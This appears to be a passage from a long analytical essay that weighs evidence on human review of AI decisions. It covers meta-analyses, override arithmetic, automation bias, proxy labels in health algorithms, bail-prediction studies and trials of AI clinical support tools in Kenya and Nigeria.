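Also unlike its predecessor, the update used agents built on OpenAI's models to screen the papers, read them and extract the numbers. A separate agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, rechecked a random 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, where the disagreements came from papers it could not open. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, but call this a sanity check because they were not independent raters.

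Finding no errors in thirty papers is still compatible with an error rate of up to about one paper in ten. Random errors at that rate would barely change an average over hundreds of experiments, but a systematic mistake, such as confusing the AI-alone condition with the AI-assisted one, could matter a lot in a set of 54. The breakdowns by type of task and collaboration also deserve caution, since the paper does not correct for the number of comparisons and calls the differences descriptive.

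### Picking the winner afterwards

Both analyses compare the combination with whichever scored higher in the experiment, people alone or the AI alone, and this biases the comparison against the combination. Suppose that people and the AI are equally good, but each average score has a random error with standard error σ. The higher score will then exceed their true ability by about 0.56σ on average. With 30 people per group, σ is about 0.18 standard deviations, so the average overestimate is about 0.10 standard deviations. If the AI's score has no random error because it gives the same answers every time, the overestimate falls to about 0.07.

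A bias of this size could account for a fair part of the −0.23, but only if the human and AI scores were close in most experiments. When one side is far ahead, luck seldom changes which one scores higher, and the bias disappears. Sorting the experiments by who was stronger has the same flaw, because some AIs reached the "AI stronger" row through a lucky score. But a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation cannot explain a loss of half a standard deviation. The bias also works against the combination in the "humans stronger" row, so the +0.46 there is, if anything, too low.

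The practical objection to this baseline is that nobody knows whether the human or the AI is more accurate until both have been tested. A hospital that has tested its doctors and its AI on its own patients can pick the better one, so a figure like −0.23 is relevant to it. A hospital that hasn't tested them might pick the worse one, so the combination may be safer.

### The arithmetic of overriding

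Emanuel's example of the 999 correct cases has a general form. Take a yes-or-no decision in which the AI answers first and a reviewer may reverse it. Let e be the AI's error rate, s the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Since there are only two answers, reversing a wrong one always makes it right. The change in accuracy is

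gain = e × s − (1 − e) × f

The first term counts the errors the reviewer fixes, and the second counts the correct answers the reviewer overturns. For example, a reviewer might catch half of the AI's errors and overturn only 5% of its correct answers over 10,000 decisions.

| AI error rate | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | +0.5 points |
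| 1% | 50 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | −4.45 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but 53% of the overrides are right in the first row and only 9% in the second. This reviewer corrects as many answers as they spoil when the AI is wrong about 9.1% of the time. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches half the errors improves accuracy only if they spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct answers.

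Cabrera's bird photographs show that reviewers can do much better than this. The AI's error rate was 27%, and working with people raised accuracy by 17 points. The participants must therefore have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any of its correct answers.

One way people fail as reviewers is automation bias, which Macnamara (2026) describes as favouring information from an automated system over a human expert even when the system is less accurate. Researchers first identified it with simple rule-based systems that always gave the same output for the same input. It may not work the same way with modern AI, but there are signs of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems perform together, describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When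 the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another study, recruiters who had a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters who had a deliberately flawed one.

Reviewers can also fail by discounting good advice. The physicians who scored 76% with GPT-4's help did hardly better than physicians without it, who scored 74%, even though GPT-4 was much more accurate on its own.

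These two failings have very different effects in the formula. A reviewer who trusts the AI completely has s = 0 and f = 0, so the gain is zero. That reviewer wastes time and gives false assurance but cannot lower the score below the AI's own. If reviewers can do nothing but approve or reverse the AI's answers, only wrong overrides can lower it that far. So when a human and AI together score below the AI alone, distrust of correct answers must be part of the reason, even if the reviewer was also complacent.

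It is hard to predict how s and f will change as AI improves. The errors that remain are probably subtler, which would lower s. Reviewers who seldom see a mistake may also stop looking for them, which would lower both. An organisation can measure s by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find, as Margondai and colleagues suggest. It should also plant answers it knows are correct, or it will reward reviewers who overturn everything.

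So far the arithmetic has counted every mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed AI error costs C times as much as a wrong override. Review then pays when C × e × s is greater than (1 − e) × f, which means

C > (1 − e) × f / (e × s)

For the reviewer above and an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.0495 / 0.005, or 9.9. Review lowers accuracy by 4.45 percentage points, but it is still worth having if missing an error is more than 9.9 times as bad as wrongly overturning a correct answer. Vaccaro and colleagues note that in radiology or bail decisions, a human may be worth keeping if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. A missed tumour could easily be ten times as bad as an unnecessary second scan. The ratio is less obvious for insulin, where too much and too little can both do serious harm.

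### What the reviewer knows

The formula takes s and f as given. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theory of where a reviewer's good and bad decisions come from. They treat the AI's answer and the person's own impression as two signals about an unknown fact, and show that the effect of AI advice on the person's accuracy has two parts:

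gain over working alone = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is the accuracy a perfect reasoner with the person's information would gain from also seeing the AI's answer. The behavioural penalty is the accuracy lost because the person combines their information with that answer imperfectly. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person is less accurate with the advice than without it.

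The sizes of the two parts depend on the overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. People tend to treat a second opinion as independent even when it rests on the same facts, so they count the shared facts twice. This habit is called correlation neglect. Radiologists in one experiment did this with an AI's predictions, and they also gave those predictions too little weight.

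Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's usual blood pressure by averaging 4 readings, and an AI does so by averaging 20. Each reading has an average squared error of 1, so the doctor's estimate has an average squared error of 1/4 and the AI's has 1/20. The doctor then combines the two estimates, weighting each by its number of readings. This weighting would be correct if all 24 readings were different, but the AI's 20 may include some of the doctor's 4.

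| Doctor's readings that the AI already has | Squared error of doctor and AI together |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.042 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.045 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.049 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.052 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.056 |

In every row the doctor does far better with the AI than without it, but in the last two rows the doctor makes the AI's estimate worse. The meta-analyses also find that people with AI do better than people alone but worse than a stronger AI on its own. Here, double-counting alone is enough to produce that pattern.

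The effect of improving the AI depends on how much its information overlaps with the human's. With little overlap, people with AI do best until the AI becomes very strong, after which the AI alone does best. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people less accurate, and they should work without it until it improves. With high overlap, the combination is never best, so the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice at every level of overlap if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. This assumes at least some overlap, because a reviewer whose information the AI lacks entirely is right to treat the two sources as independent and always helps, as the first row of the table shows.

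A doctor's and an AI's judgments can be far more useful together than the accuracy of either one alone suggests, if they draw on independent information. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted and flags a patient, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient based on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

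Most experiments give the participant and the AI the same case, as the medical vignettes did, which leaves little room for such independent information. Even then, participants can notice things the AI misses, as the people classifying birds presumably did when they looked at the pictures.

### Kinds of review that few experiments tried

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The evidence against this simplest form of per-case review is fairly strong when the AI is clearly better than the reviewer, the answer is one of a few options, and the reviewer has no extra information. There is little evidence against other arrangements because researchers have seldom tried them.

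Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. Their four results averaged +0.22 against the better of the human or the AI alone, but four results are too few to distinguish that average from zero. In one experiment, physical therapists gave the AI feedback on particular features of each patient's rehabilitation exercises, and the AI used it in its assessment. The combination was right 93% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the therapists alone 75%. In another, the AI classified the images on which it predicted it would be more accurate than a person, and passed the rest to a human. Together they reached 84%, against 75% for the AI and 67% for the people. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had written, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, against 5.8 for summaries people wrote unaided. In the two experiments where the combination did best, people did not have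 to look at a finished answer and decide whether to believe it.

The typical participant in these studies also had no practice, attended one session and judged about 30 cases, according to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten papers included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, the combination averaged −0.17 against the better of the human or the AI alone. With it, the average was +0.12, although neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The 2024 analysis had found that explanations made no difference overall, perhaps because these two effects cancelled out.

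Kahneman and Klein would predict this, but the evidence is weak. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The finding could also strengthen or weaken the case for human review, depending on the workplace. Experiments without feedback are artificial if reviewers at work find out how their cases turned out, but quite realistic if they don't, as happens to a doctor whose patients go elsewhere.

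The pooled studies also include little open-ended work, since most of their tasks have a short list of answers. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, which is not in that pool, reports on a large collaboration in which teams checked whether published social science findings held up. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams by 25 percentage points at proposing thorough robustness checks (tests of whether a finding survives different methods) and by 33 points at carrying them out. Newer models may have closed some of that gap, but this task is closer than sorting pictures to what people want from AI agents.

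This literature contains hardly any studies of monitors or auditors. Both meta-analyses compare the human and AI working together with the better of the two working alone. For this comparison, an experiment must score the human, the AI and the pair on the same task, but the effect of an audit would appear only in later cases.

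## What a decision requires beyond a prediction

A reviewer who lowers the score should count as a failure only if premise 3 of the accuracy argument holds and the score captures what matters in the decision. But besides a prediction, a decision requires a list of possible actions and their payoffs, meaning how good or bad each result would be for everyone it affects.

Decision theory has a standard way of combining these. For each action, take the payoff of every possible outcome, multiply it by the probability of that outcome if one takes the action, and add up the products. The total is the action's expected payoff. The rule is to choose the action a with the largest value of

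sum over all outcomes y of P(y | x, a) × U(a, y)

where x is the available information, P(y | x, a) is the probability of outcome y given that information and that action, and U(a, y) is the payoff.

Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has a payoff of −1 because it is a nuisance, and getting soaked has a payoff of −5. Leaving the umbrella at home has an average payoff of 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5, so it is better to carry it. The same is true whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. For someone whose payoff from getting soaked is only −2, it is better to leave the umbrella at home on the same forecast.

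As with the parolees, a forecaster scored only on correct answers would get the best possible score by saying "no rain" every time. That would be bad advice for anyone who puts a soaking at −5. Over 100 such days, they would lose 150 points by following it and 100 by always carrying the umbrella.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

The umbrella comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, who contrast it with a rain dance. Carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, so a good forecast is all the owner needs. A policymaker in a drought who is thinking of paying for a rain dance needs to know how much more rain would fall with the dance than without it, and even a perfect weather forecast can't answer that. In their notation, π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome:

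dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The left side of the equation is the change in payoff from changing the action. The term ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) is the action's direct effect on the payoff. This effect depends on the outcome (an umbrella is worth more in the rain), so estimating it requires predicting the outcome. The remaining term is the action's effect on the outcome multiplied by how much the outcome matters, and estimating it requires knowing how the action changes the outcome. This causal term is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, while the direct term is zero for a rain dance, apart from any fee paid to the dancers.

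Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many policy problems are like the umbrella, and their main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does a patient little good if they die within the year. Of 98,090 older Americans in their sample who had the operation in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. That looks low, but a model trained on insurance claims could pick out patients for whom the risk was far higher. Among the riskiest 1%, 43.5% died in that period. (The paper's text says 56%, but the 43.5% in its table fits its other figures.)

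They then simulated giving the operations planned for the riskiest tenth of patients to other eligible patients at medium risk. Across Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, this would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object that about four people would lose an operation for each futile one averted. That count leaves out the people who get those operations instead. If everyone who survives the year benefits equally, the swap produces 10,512 more useful operations at no extra cost. Their better objection is that patients may not benefit equally, and that some would accept a high risk of dying for the chance to walk without pain. Kleinberg and colleagues did check whether the riskiest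 patients seemed to need surgery more, by looking at their doctor visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections, and found no significant difference. But these measures reflect the severity of the joint problem, and two people with equally bad knees may still be willing to accept different risks, a difference that a better mortality forecast would not reveal.

### Who sets the payoffs

The formula for the umbrella and the rain dance takes the payoffs as known. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call determining those payoffs judgment, and distinguish it from prediction. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) summarises their view that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so organisations use more of it, and that this can change the value of the judgment that goes with it.

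It doesn't follow that a human must do the judging. A language model can sensibly describe how much most patients dread dialysis. But its score on a diagnostic test is not evidence that it judges payoffs well, because the test's designers had already decided what each answer was worth. Hill adds that a machine can apply a badly chosen criterion to far more cases than a person could. Having several models check each other may help less than expected, because a study he cites found that nine leading language models, used as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes.

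### When the label is a poor proxy

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use software to rank patients by risk. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the risk scores from one widely used tool with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

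Patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for enrolment. At that threshold, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The disparity arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of illness, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, and by some measures of accuracy cost was a good proxy for illness. But in this hospital's data, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average (1.90 against 1.20), while their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). They also made fewer outpatient visits and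 nearly twice as many emergency visits.

If a nurse had moved a sicker Black patient up a list ranked by predicted cost, the list would have predicted cost less accurately but better identified who needed help. The nurse's change would have counted as an error in an experiment that used cost as its label. An AI agent has the same fault if its goal is misspecified, meaning that its objective differs from what its principals want.

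Even a correct prediction of illness would not be enough to decide who should get the programme. It is meant for the patients who would benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that identifying them is a causal question. Health systems turn it into a prediction problem by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. That may be roughly true, but a patient with advanced disease might gain less from a nurse's phone calls than someone whose diabetes has just begun to worsen.

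Labels that come from human behaviour can also mislead. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recommender system whose designers hope to learn what people prefer. The system predicts clicks, but people often click mindlessly. Similarly, software that imitates a radiologist predicts the diagnosis made in the moment, when the goal is the diagnosis the radiologist would reach on reflection.

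### When the score leaves out a payoff

Even if the label is exactly right, a score may leave out something a human decision-maker cares about.

Suppose a judge has 200 defendants awaiting trial and 100 jail places. Half are the only carers of young children, and they have a 50% chance of committing an offence if released. The others have no dependants and a 40% chance. Each offence does 10 units of harm, and jailing someone does 3, or 6 if children lose their carer. A rule that jails the riskiest defendants will jail all the carers, while a judge who counts the harm to the children will jail the others.

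| | Jailed | Offences by those released | Harm from offences | Harm from jailing | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 100 carers | 40 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Judge | 100 others | 50 | 500 | 300 | 800 |

Jailing a carer prevents 5 units of harm on average and causes 6, while jailing one of the others prevents 4 and causes 3. The rule is based only on offences, so it jails the carers, while the judge jails an equal number of the others. The judge does 25% worse than the rule on offences but causes 20% less harm overall. This could happen even if the judge's forecasts were identical to the rule's, or slightly worse. The rule could also be changed to include the harm of jailing, and it would then jail the same people as the judge.

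A hidden aim can't excuse every human error, since one can always imagine an aim that makes a bad decision look wise. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) tested this kind of explanation on real bail decisions by training an algorithm to predict what the judges would do. They concluded that a key problem was that judges seemed to respond to noise as if it were signal. In their simulations, the algorithm's release decisions also reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and reduced racial disparities, so the judges' poorer results can't be explained by a concern for preventing violent crime or for racial equity.

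This makes hidden aims a less likely explanation for much of the gap, but it doesn't rule them out. A judge might release a defendant after learning in court that the defendant has two small children at home. If the file doesn't mention the children, the decision will look like noise to anyone who has only the file. A court could ask judges to write down why they depart from the algorithm's advice, then check whether the reasons are sound and whether each judge applies them consistently.

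### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think that failures like these are normal. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that apply machine learning to predict an individual's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 potential examples, and studied eight that were in wide use and had serious consequences. They make seven objections:

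1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city, but extra teaching would help only the one who is failing.
2. The label may differ from what people care about. COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, predicts arrests because nobody can observe all crimes, and arrests also depend on where the police patrol.
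3. The system may be used on a population unlike the one it learned from. A pretrial tool based on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions went into use in some places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common, and its thresholds led them to detain too many people.
4. Some social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. A simple model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137.
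5. No technical fix removes unequal error rates. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that means the same thing for both will wrongly flag the harmless members of one group more often than those of the other.
6. The people affected often can't contest the result. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud in a scandal that brought down the government.
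7. People change their behaviour to suit the score. One proposal would have given kidneys to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. Since younger patients would then have had a better chance, people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after them.

Other research supports the fourth objection. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) note in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that predictions of how people's lives turn out can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances in AI. They interviewed 40 families from a study spanning several decades to find out why.

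Wang and colleagues conclude from these objections that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer shows otherwise. They suggest instead using simple categories that the public can understand and argue about, such as those that gave healthcare workers and older people priority for COVID-19 vaccines. Where no one can predict who will do well, they would consider a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

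"Against Predictive Optimization" reports at least partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight systems it examines. However, "partial" includes evidence about similar systems and the paper's own reasoning about what probably goes wrong. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence is partial on every point. The eight systems were also chosen for the seriousness of their consequences, so the findings are weaker evidence about systems with lower stakes. The paper accepts that a travel agency may harmlessly predict who wants a holiday.

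A bigger limitation is that they mostly compare the systems with their developers' claims. Someone deciding whether to use the software needs to know how it compares with the people it would replace, and only some of the evidence addresses that. One study they cite found that a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made recommendations with larger racial disparities than existed before its introduction. Another found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which casts doubt on premise 1 for that task.

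### Human proxies

Human decision-makers use bad proxies too, and they seldom say which. A doctor choosing patients for extra help might go by who comes to the clinic most often. In Obermeyer's data that would favour White patients, much as cost did, but no document would show it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is inaccurate, biased and arbitrary, and that people can make decisions without stating even a vague goal. They also grant that formalising an objective makes discrimination easier to see.

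Once an objective is in writing, people can change it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that an algorithm no longer had the racial bias when it stopped using cost as the proxy for need. Changing the habits of thousands of doctors would be much harder, even if someone had worked out what those habits were.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats human judgment as the safe default, but it has limits. Most large commercial algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect their objectives. Obermeyer's team had unusually good access, but health systems across the country were already using the algorithm when the study appeared. A single badly chosen label can affect millions of people, whereas doctors' biases at least vary from one doctor to another. Wang and colleagues add that people often work out what they value while deciding cases, and that a fixed objective cuts this process short.

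The reply also depends on a form of human oversight. People, rather than the algorithm, discovered that cost was a poor measure of need by comparing the algorithm's scores with the patients' health, and they proposed a different label. The episode is therefore a good argument for system-level audits, but it doesn't support removing oversight altogether. It is also some evidence that audits can correct errors that would be very difficult to correct in thousands of separate human decisions.

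### How far premise 3 holds for narrow tasks

Accuracy captures more of what matters for some of the five tasks in the JAMA article than for others. Diagnosis is the closest to an umbrella problem, because a doctor's opinion doesn't change which disease the patient has and the label is often trustworthy. Accuracy therefore captures most of what matters in diagnosis, as long as the system reports probabilities and the score gives more weight to worse mistakes. The case is less clear for prescribing treatment that follows the guidelines. Guideline writers have already weighed the payoffs, but for typical patients, so a score for following the guidelines will penalise a doctor who departs from them for a good reason.

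Insulin dosing passes for a different reason. Choosing a dose is a causal question because the dose changes the patient's blood sugar, but the 2023 trial measured what happened when patients used the system. Clinicians could also write the main payoffs into the system's targets and limits in advance. Premise 3 is a reasonable approximation for tasks like this, and a reviewer who lowers the score is probably doing harm.

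Managing a chronic disease over several years has no such label. One patient may reasonably accept worse blood sugar in exchange for fewer injections or a less restricted diet, while another with the same chart may refuse. An AI could ask both what they want, perhaps more patiently than a busy doctor would. But someone would first have to decide how much their answers should count, and accurate blood sugar predictions would not show that the AI or its designers had decided this well.

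## Comparing decisions when outcomes are missing, delayed or disputed

Even when people agree on what a decision is for and how much each result counts, they can compare an AI with a human only if they know how each one's decisions turned out, and often they don't. The decision itself can prevent anyone from observing the outcome, the outcome can take years to arrive, or expert opinion may be the only thing to check an answer against.

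### Missing outcomes

Court records show what defendants did after release only for those whom judges chose to release, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Such records have selective labels, meaning that earlier decisions determined which cases have a known outcome. The problem goes back to the beginnings of statistical prediction, when Burgess built his tally from men the parole board had already released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites the findings of Meehl, Dawes and Grove, and warns that the available data often have this flaw.

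The flaw matters most when the judge knows something that the file omits. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but the judge notices that 60 of them have relatives in court to support them, and releases only those 60. Six of them commit an offence. Of the 40 in jail, 20 would have done so if released. An algorithm trained on the court's records finds a 10% offence rate for such files and recommends releasing all 100, when the true rate is 26%. As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the human knows a fact that the algorithm lacks, but here the records can't reveal the algorithm's mistake because they don't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

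Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this in their study of bail decisions in New York City. Cases reach judges more or less at random, so judges see similar groups of defendants, but some release many more than others. The outcomes of the lenient judges' extra releases show what some of the people jailed by stricter judges would have done. The invented numbers below illustrate the method, with 1,000 defendants in each row.

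| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Offences by those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 100 | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judges | 200 | 800 | 150 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails 100 more | 200 | 800 | 130 |

In the bottom row, the algorithm ranks the 900 people whom the lenient judges released and jails the 100 with the highest predicted risk. All 900 outcomes are known, so the researchers don't have to guess. Jailing 100 more people prevents 50 offences if the algorithm chooses them and 30 if strict judges do.

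This comparison can test the algorithm's choice of which additional defendants to jail, but not its choice of which defendants jailed by lenient judges to release. The study's best-known estimates are that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These come from a policy simulation that estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. If judges used useful information missing from the records, such as whether relatives came to court, the simulation overstates the gains. The comparison between lenient and strict judges doesn't depend on these estimated outcomes and also favoured the algorithm, so some gain seems likely even if 24.7% is too high.

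A court that followed this evidence and replaced all its judges with one algorithm would lose the differences in leniency that made the study possible. It would not learn how the people the algorithm jailed would have behaved if released. It could recover some of that information by releasing a few borderline defendants at random, if the law and the public allowed it.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

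A trial can avoid some of these difficulties by randomising whether the judge sees the algorithm's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial of 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge chose between cash bail, where the defendant must deposit money to go free, and release on a signature. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

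Randomisation makes it possible to compare errors that nobody can count. Let G be the number of defendants in each half who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows G, but it should be about the same in both halves. The number of people who got cash bail unnecessarily is then

unnecessary bail = G − (released and stayed out of trouble)

Suppose that each half has 1,000 cases, and that G people in each half would stay out of trouble if released. Without the score, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 stay out of trouble and 150 do not. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 590 stay out of trouble and 130 do not. The judge therefore makes 20 fewer mistaken releases with the score. Unnecessary bail rises from G − 600 cases to G − 590, an increase of ten whatever G is, so the judge makes ten fewer mistakes overall.

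In the real trial, seeing the score made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24% after seeing it, so the advice had some influence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the same trial, also found little overall effect. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider literature and concludes that AI decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far.

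For the accuracy argument, the comparison with the score alone matters more. No defendant's case was actually decided by the formula without a judge, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. A simplified version of their reasoning uses the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score. Where the judge and the score chose the same action, they made the same mistakes, and those cases cancel out. That leaves two groups:

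- In 195 cases the score recommended cash bail but the judge released the defendant, so the outcome is known.
- In 89 cases the score recommended release but the judge set cash bail, so nobody knows what the defendant would have done on a signature.

Even under the assumption most favorable to the score, that all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, it makes fewer mistakes than the judge only if more than 53 of the 195 (27%) went on to offend. About 5% of the defendants in the trial committed a new violent crime, so the score almost certainly makes more mistakes than the judge on that outcome. About 25% committed a new crime of any kind, so that comparison is much closer.

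The full analysis supports this sketch. Relying on the score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, and to significantly more errors overall for violent crime. Llama 3, an openly available language model, was also harsher than the judge, but it is now an old model and received only the information about each defendant that the score used.

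The result depends on how bad each kind of error is, as it did for reviewers who override an AI. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied how bad they assumed unnecessary cash bail to be relative to a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below those values, the data did not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any value between 0.01 and 100. The paper's introduction reports that the score made significantly more errors for missed court dates, but that is hard to reconcile with a threshold above 1.

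These results rest on a few assumptions. The score must affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so a judge who told a defendant about it might invalidate the comparison. Decisions in one case must not influence the next case. A decision counts as correct if it matches what the defendant would do if released on a signature, even though cash bail might not have prevented the offence. The data are interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the paper uses them mainly to illustrate its method.

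The Wisconsin result contradicts the New York one less directly than it seems to. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the algorithm with judges at the same rate of jailing, which tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. The Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%, so some of the formula's extra errors come from its cutoff for recommending bail. The same score with a more lenient cutoff might have matched the judge or done better. But a court that replaced its judges with the formula would get the cutoff as well as the ranking, so the Wisconsin trial is the better guide to the effects of that replacement.

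### Delayed outcomes

Outcomes are missing less often in medicine than in the courts, but many take years to appear. Doctors treat high blood pressure, for example, to prevent a stroke a decade later. Researchers who want an answer sooner use a proxy, often a doctor's opinion of the written record. Three African studies of AI assistants show how much the choice of proxy affects the result.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Some clinicians used AI Consult, a language model that checks their work during the visit and alerts them only when there might be an error. Physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

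The Kenyan trial that Ranji cited measured the same tool's effect on patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

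In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, to write a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revise the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected care. The physician later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The team also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, and had academic physicians rate some of the plans from the notes alone.

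| Study | Measure | Result with AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2025 | Physicians reading the records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
| Kenya, 2026 | Experts rating 2,000 sets of notes | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Kenya, 2026 | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2%, against 2.0% without AI (no significant difference) |
| Nigeria, 2026 | Academic physicians reading the notes | Better plans |
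| Nigeria, 2026 | Physicians who had examined the patient | Little or no improvement |
| Nigeria, 2026 | Laboratory tests | Mixed, with no significant rise in detected disease |

In all three studies, people who read only the notes thought the AI had helped. The benefit shrank or vanished when researchers checked against the patient. Abaluck and colleagues explain that a reviewer of notes mostly judges whether the record is internally consistent, and cannot account for symptoms the clinician missed or chose not to record. A language model is very good at making a record complete and consistent. If the health worker never asked about a symptom, the revised note may be better written but still describe the wrong illness.

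The University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped run the Kenyan trial, overstated the evidence in its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The experts rated written diagnoses and plans, and the trial found no significant difference in whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

Still, the Kenyan trial leaves open the possibility that the tool helps patients. Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI in the raw figures, but the odds were 23% lower after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.55 to 1.08, where 1 means no effect). The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the trial randomised clinicians, who were spread unevenly across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for instance, 329 patients saw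 a clinician who had the AI and only 24 saw one who did not.

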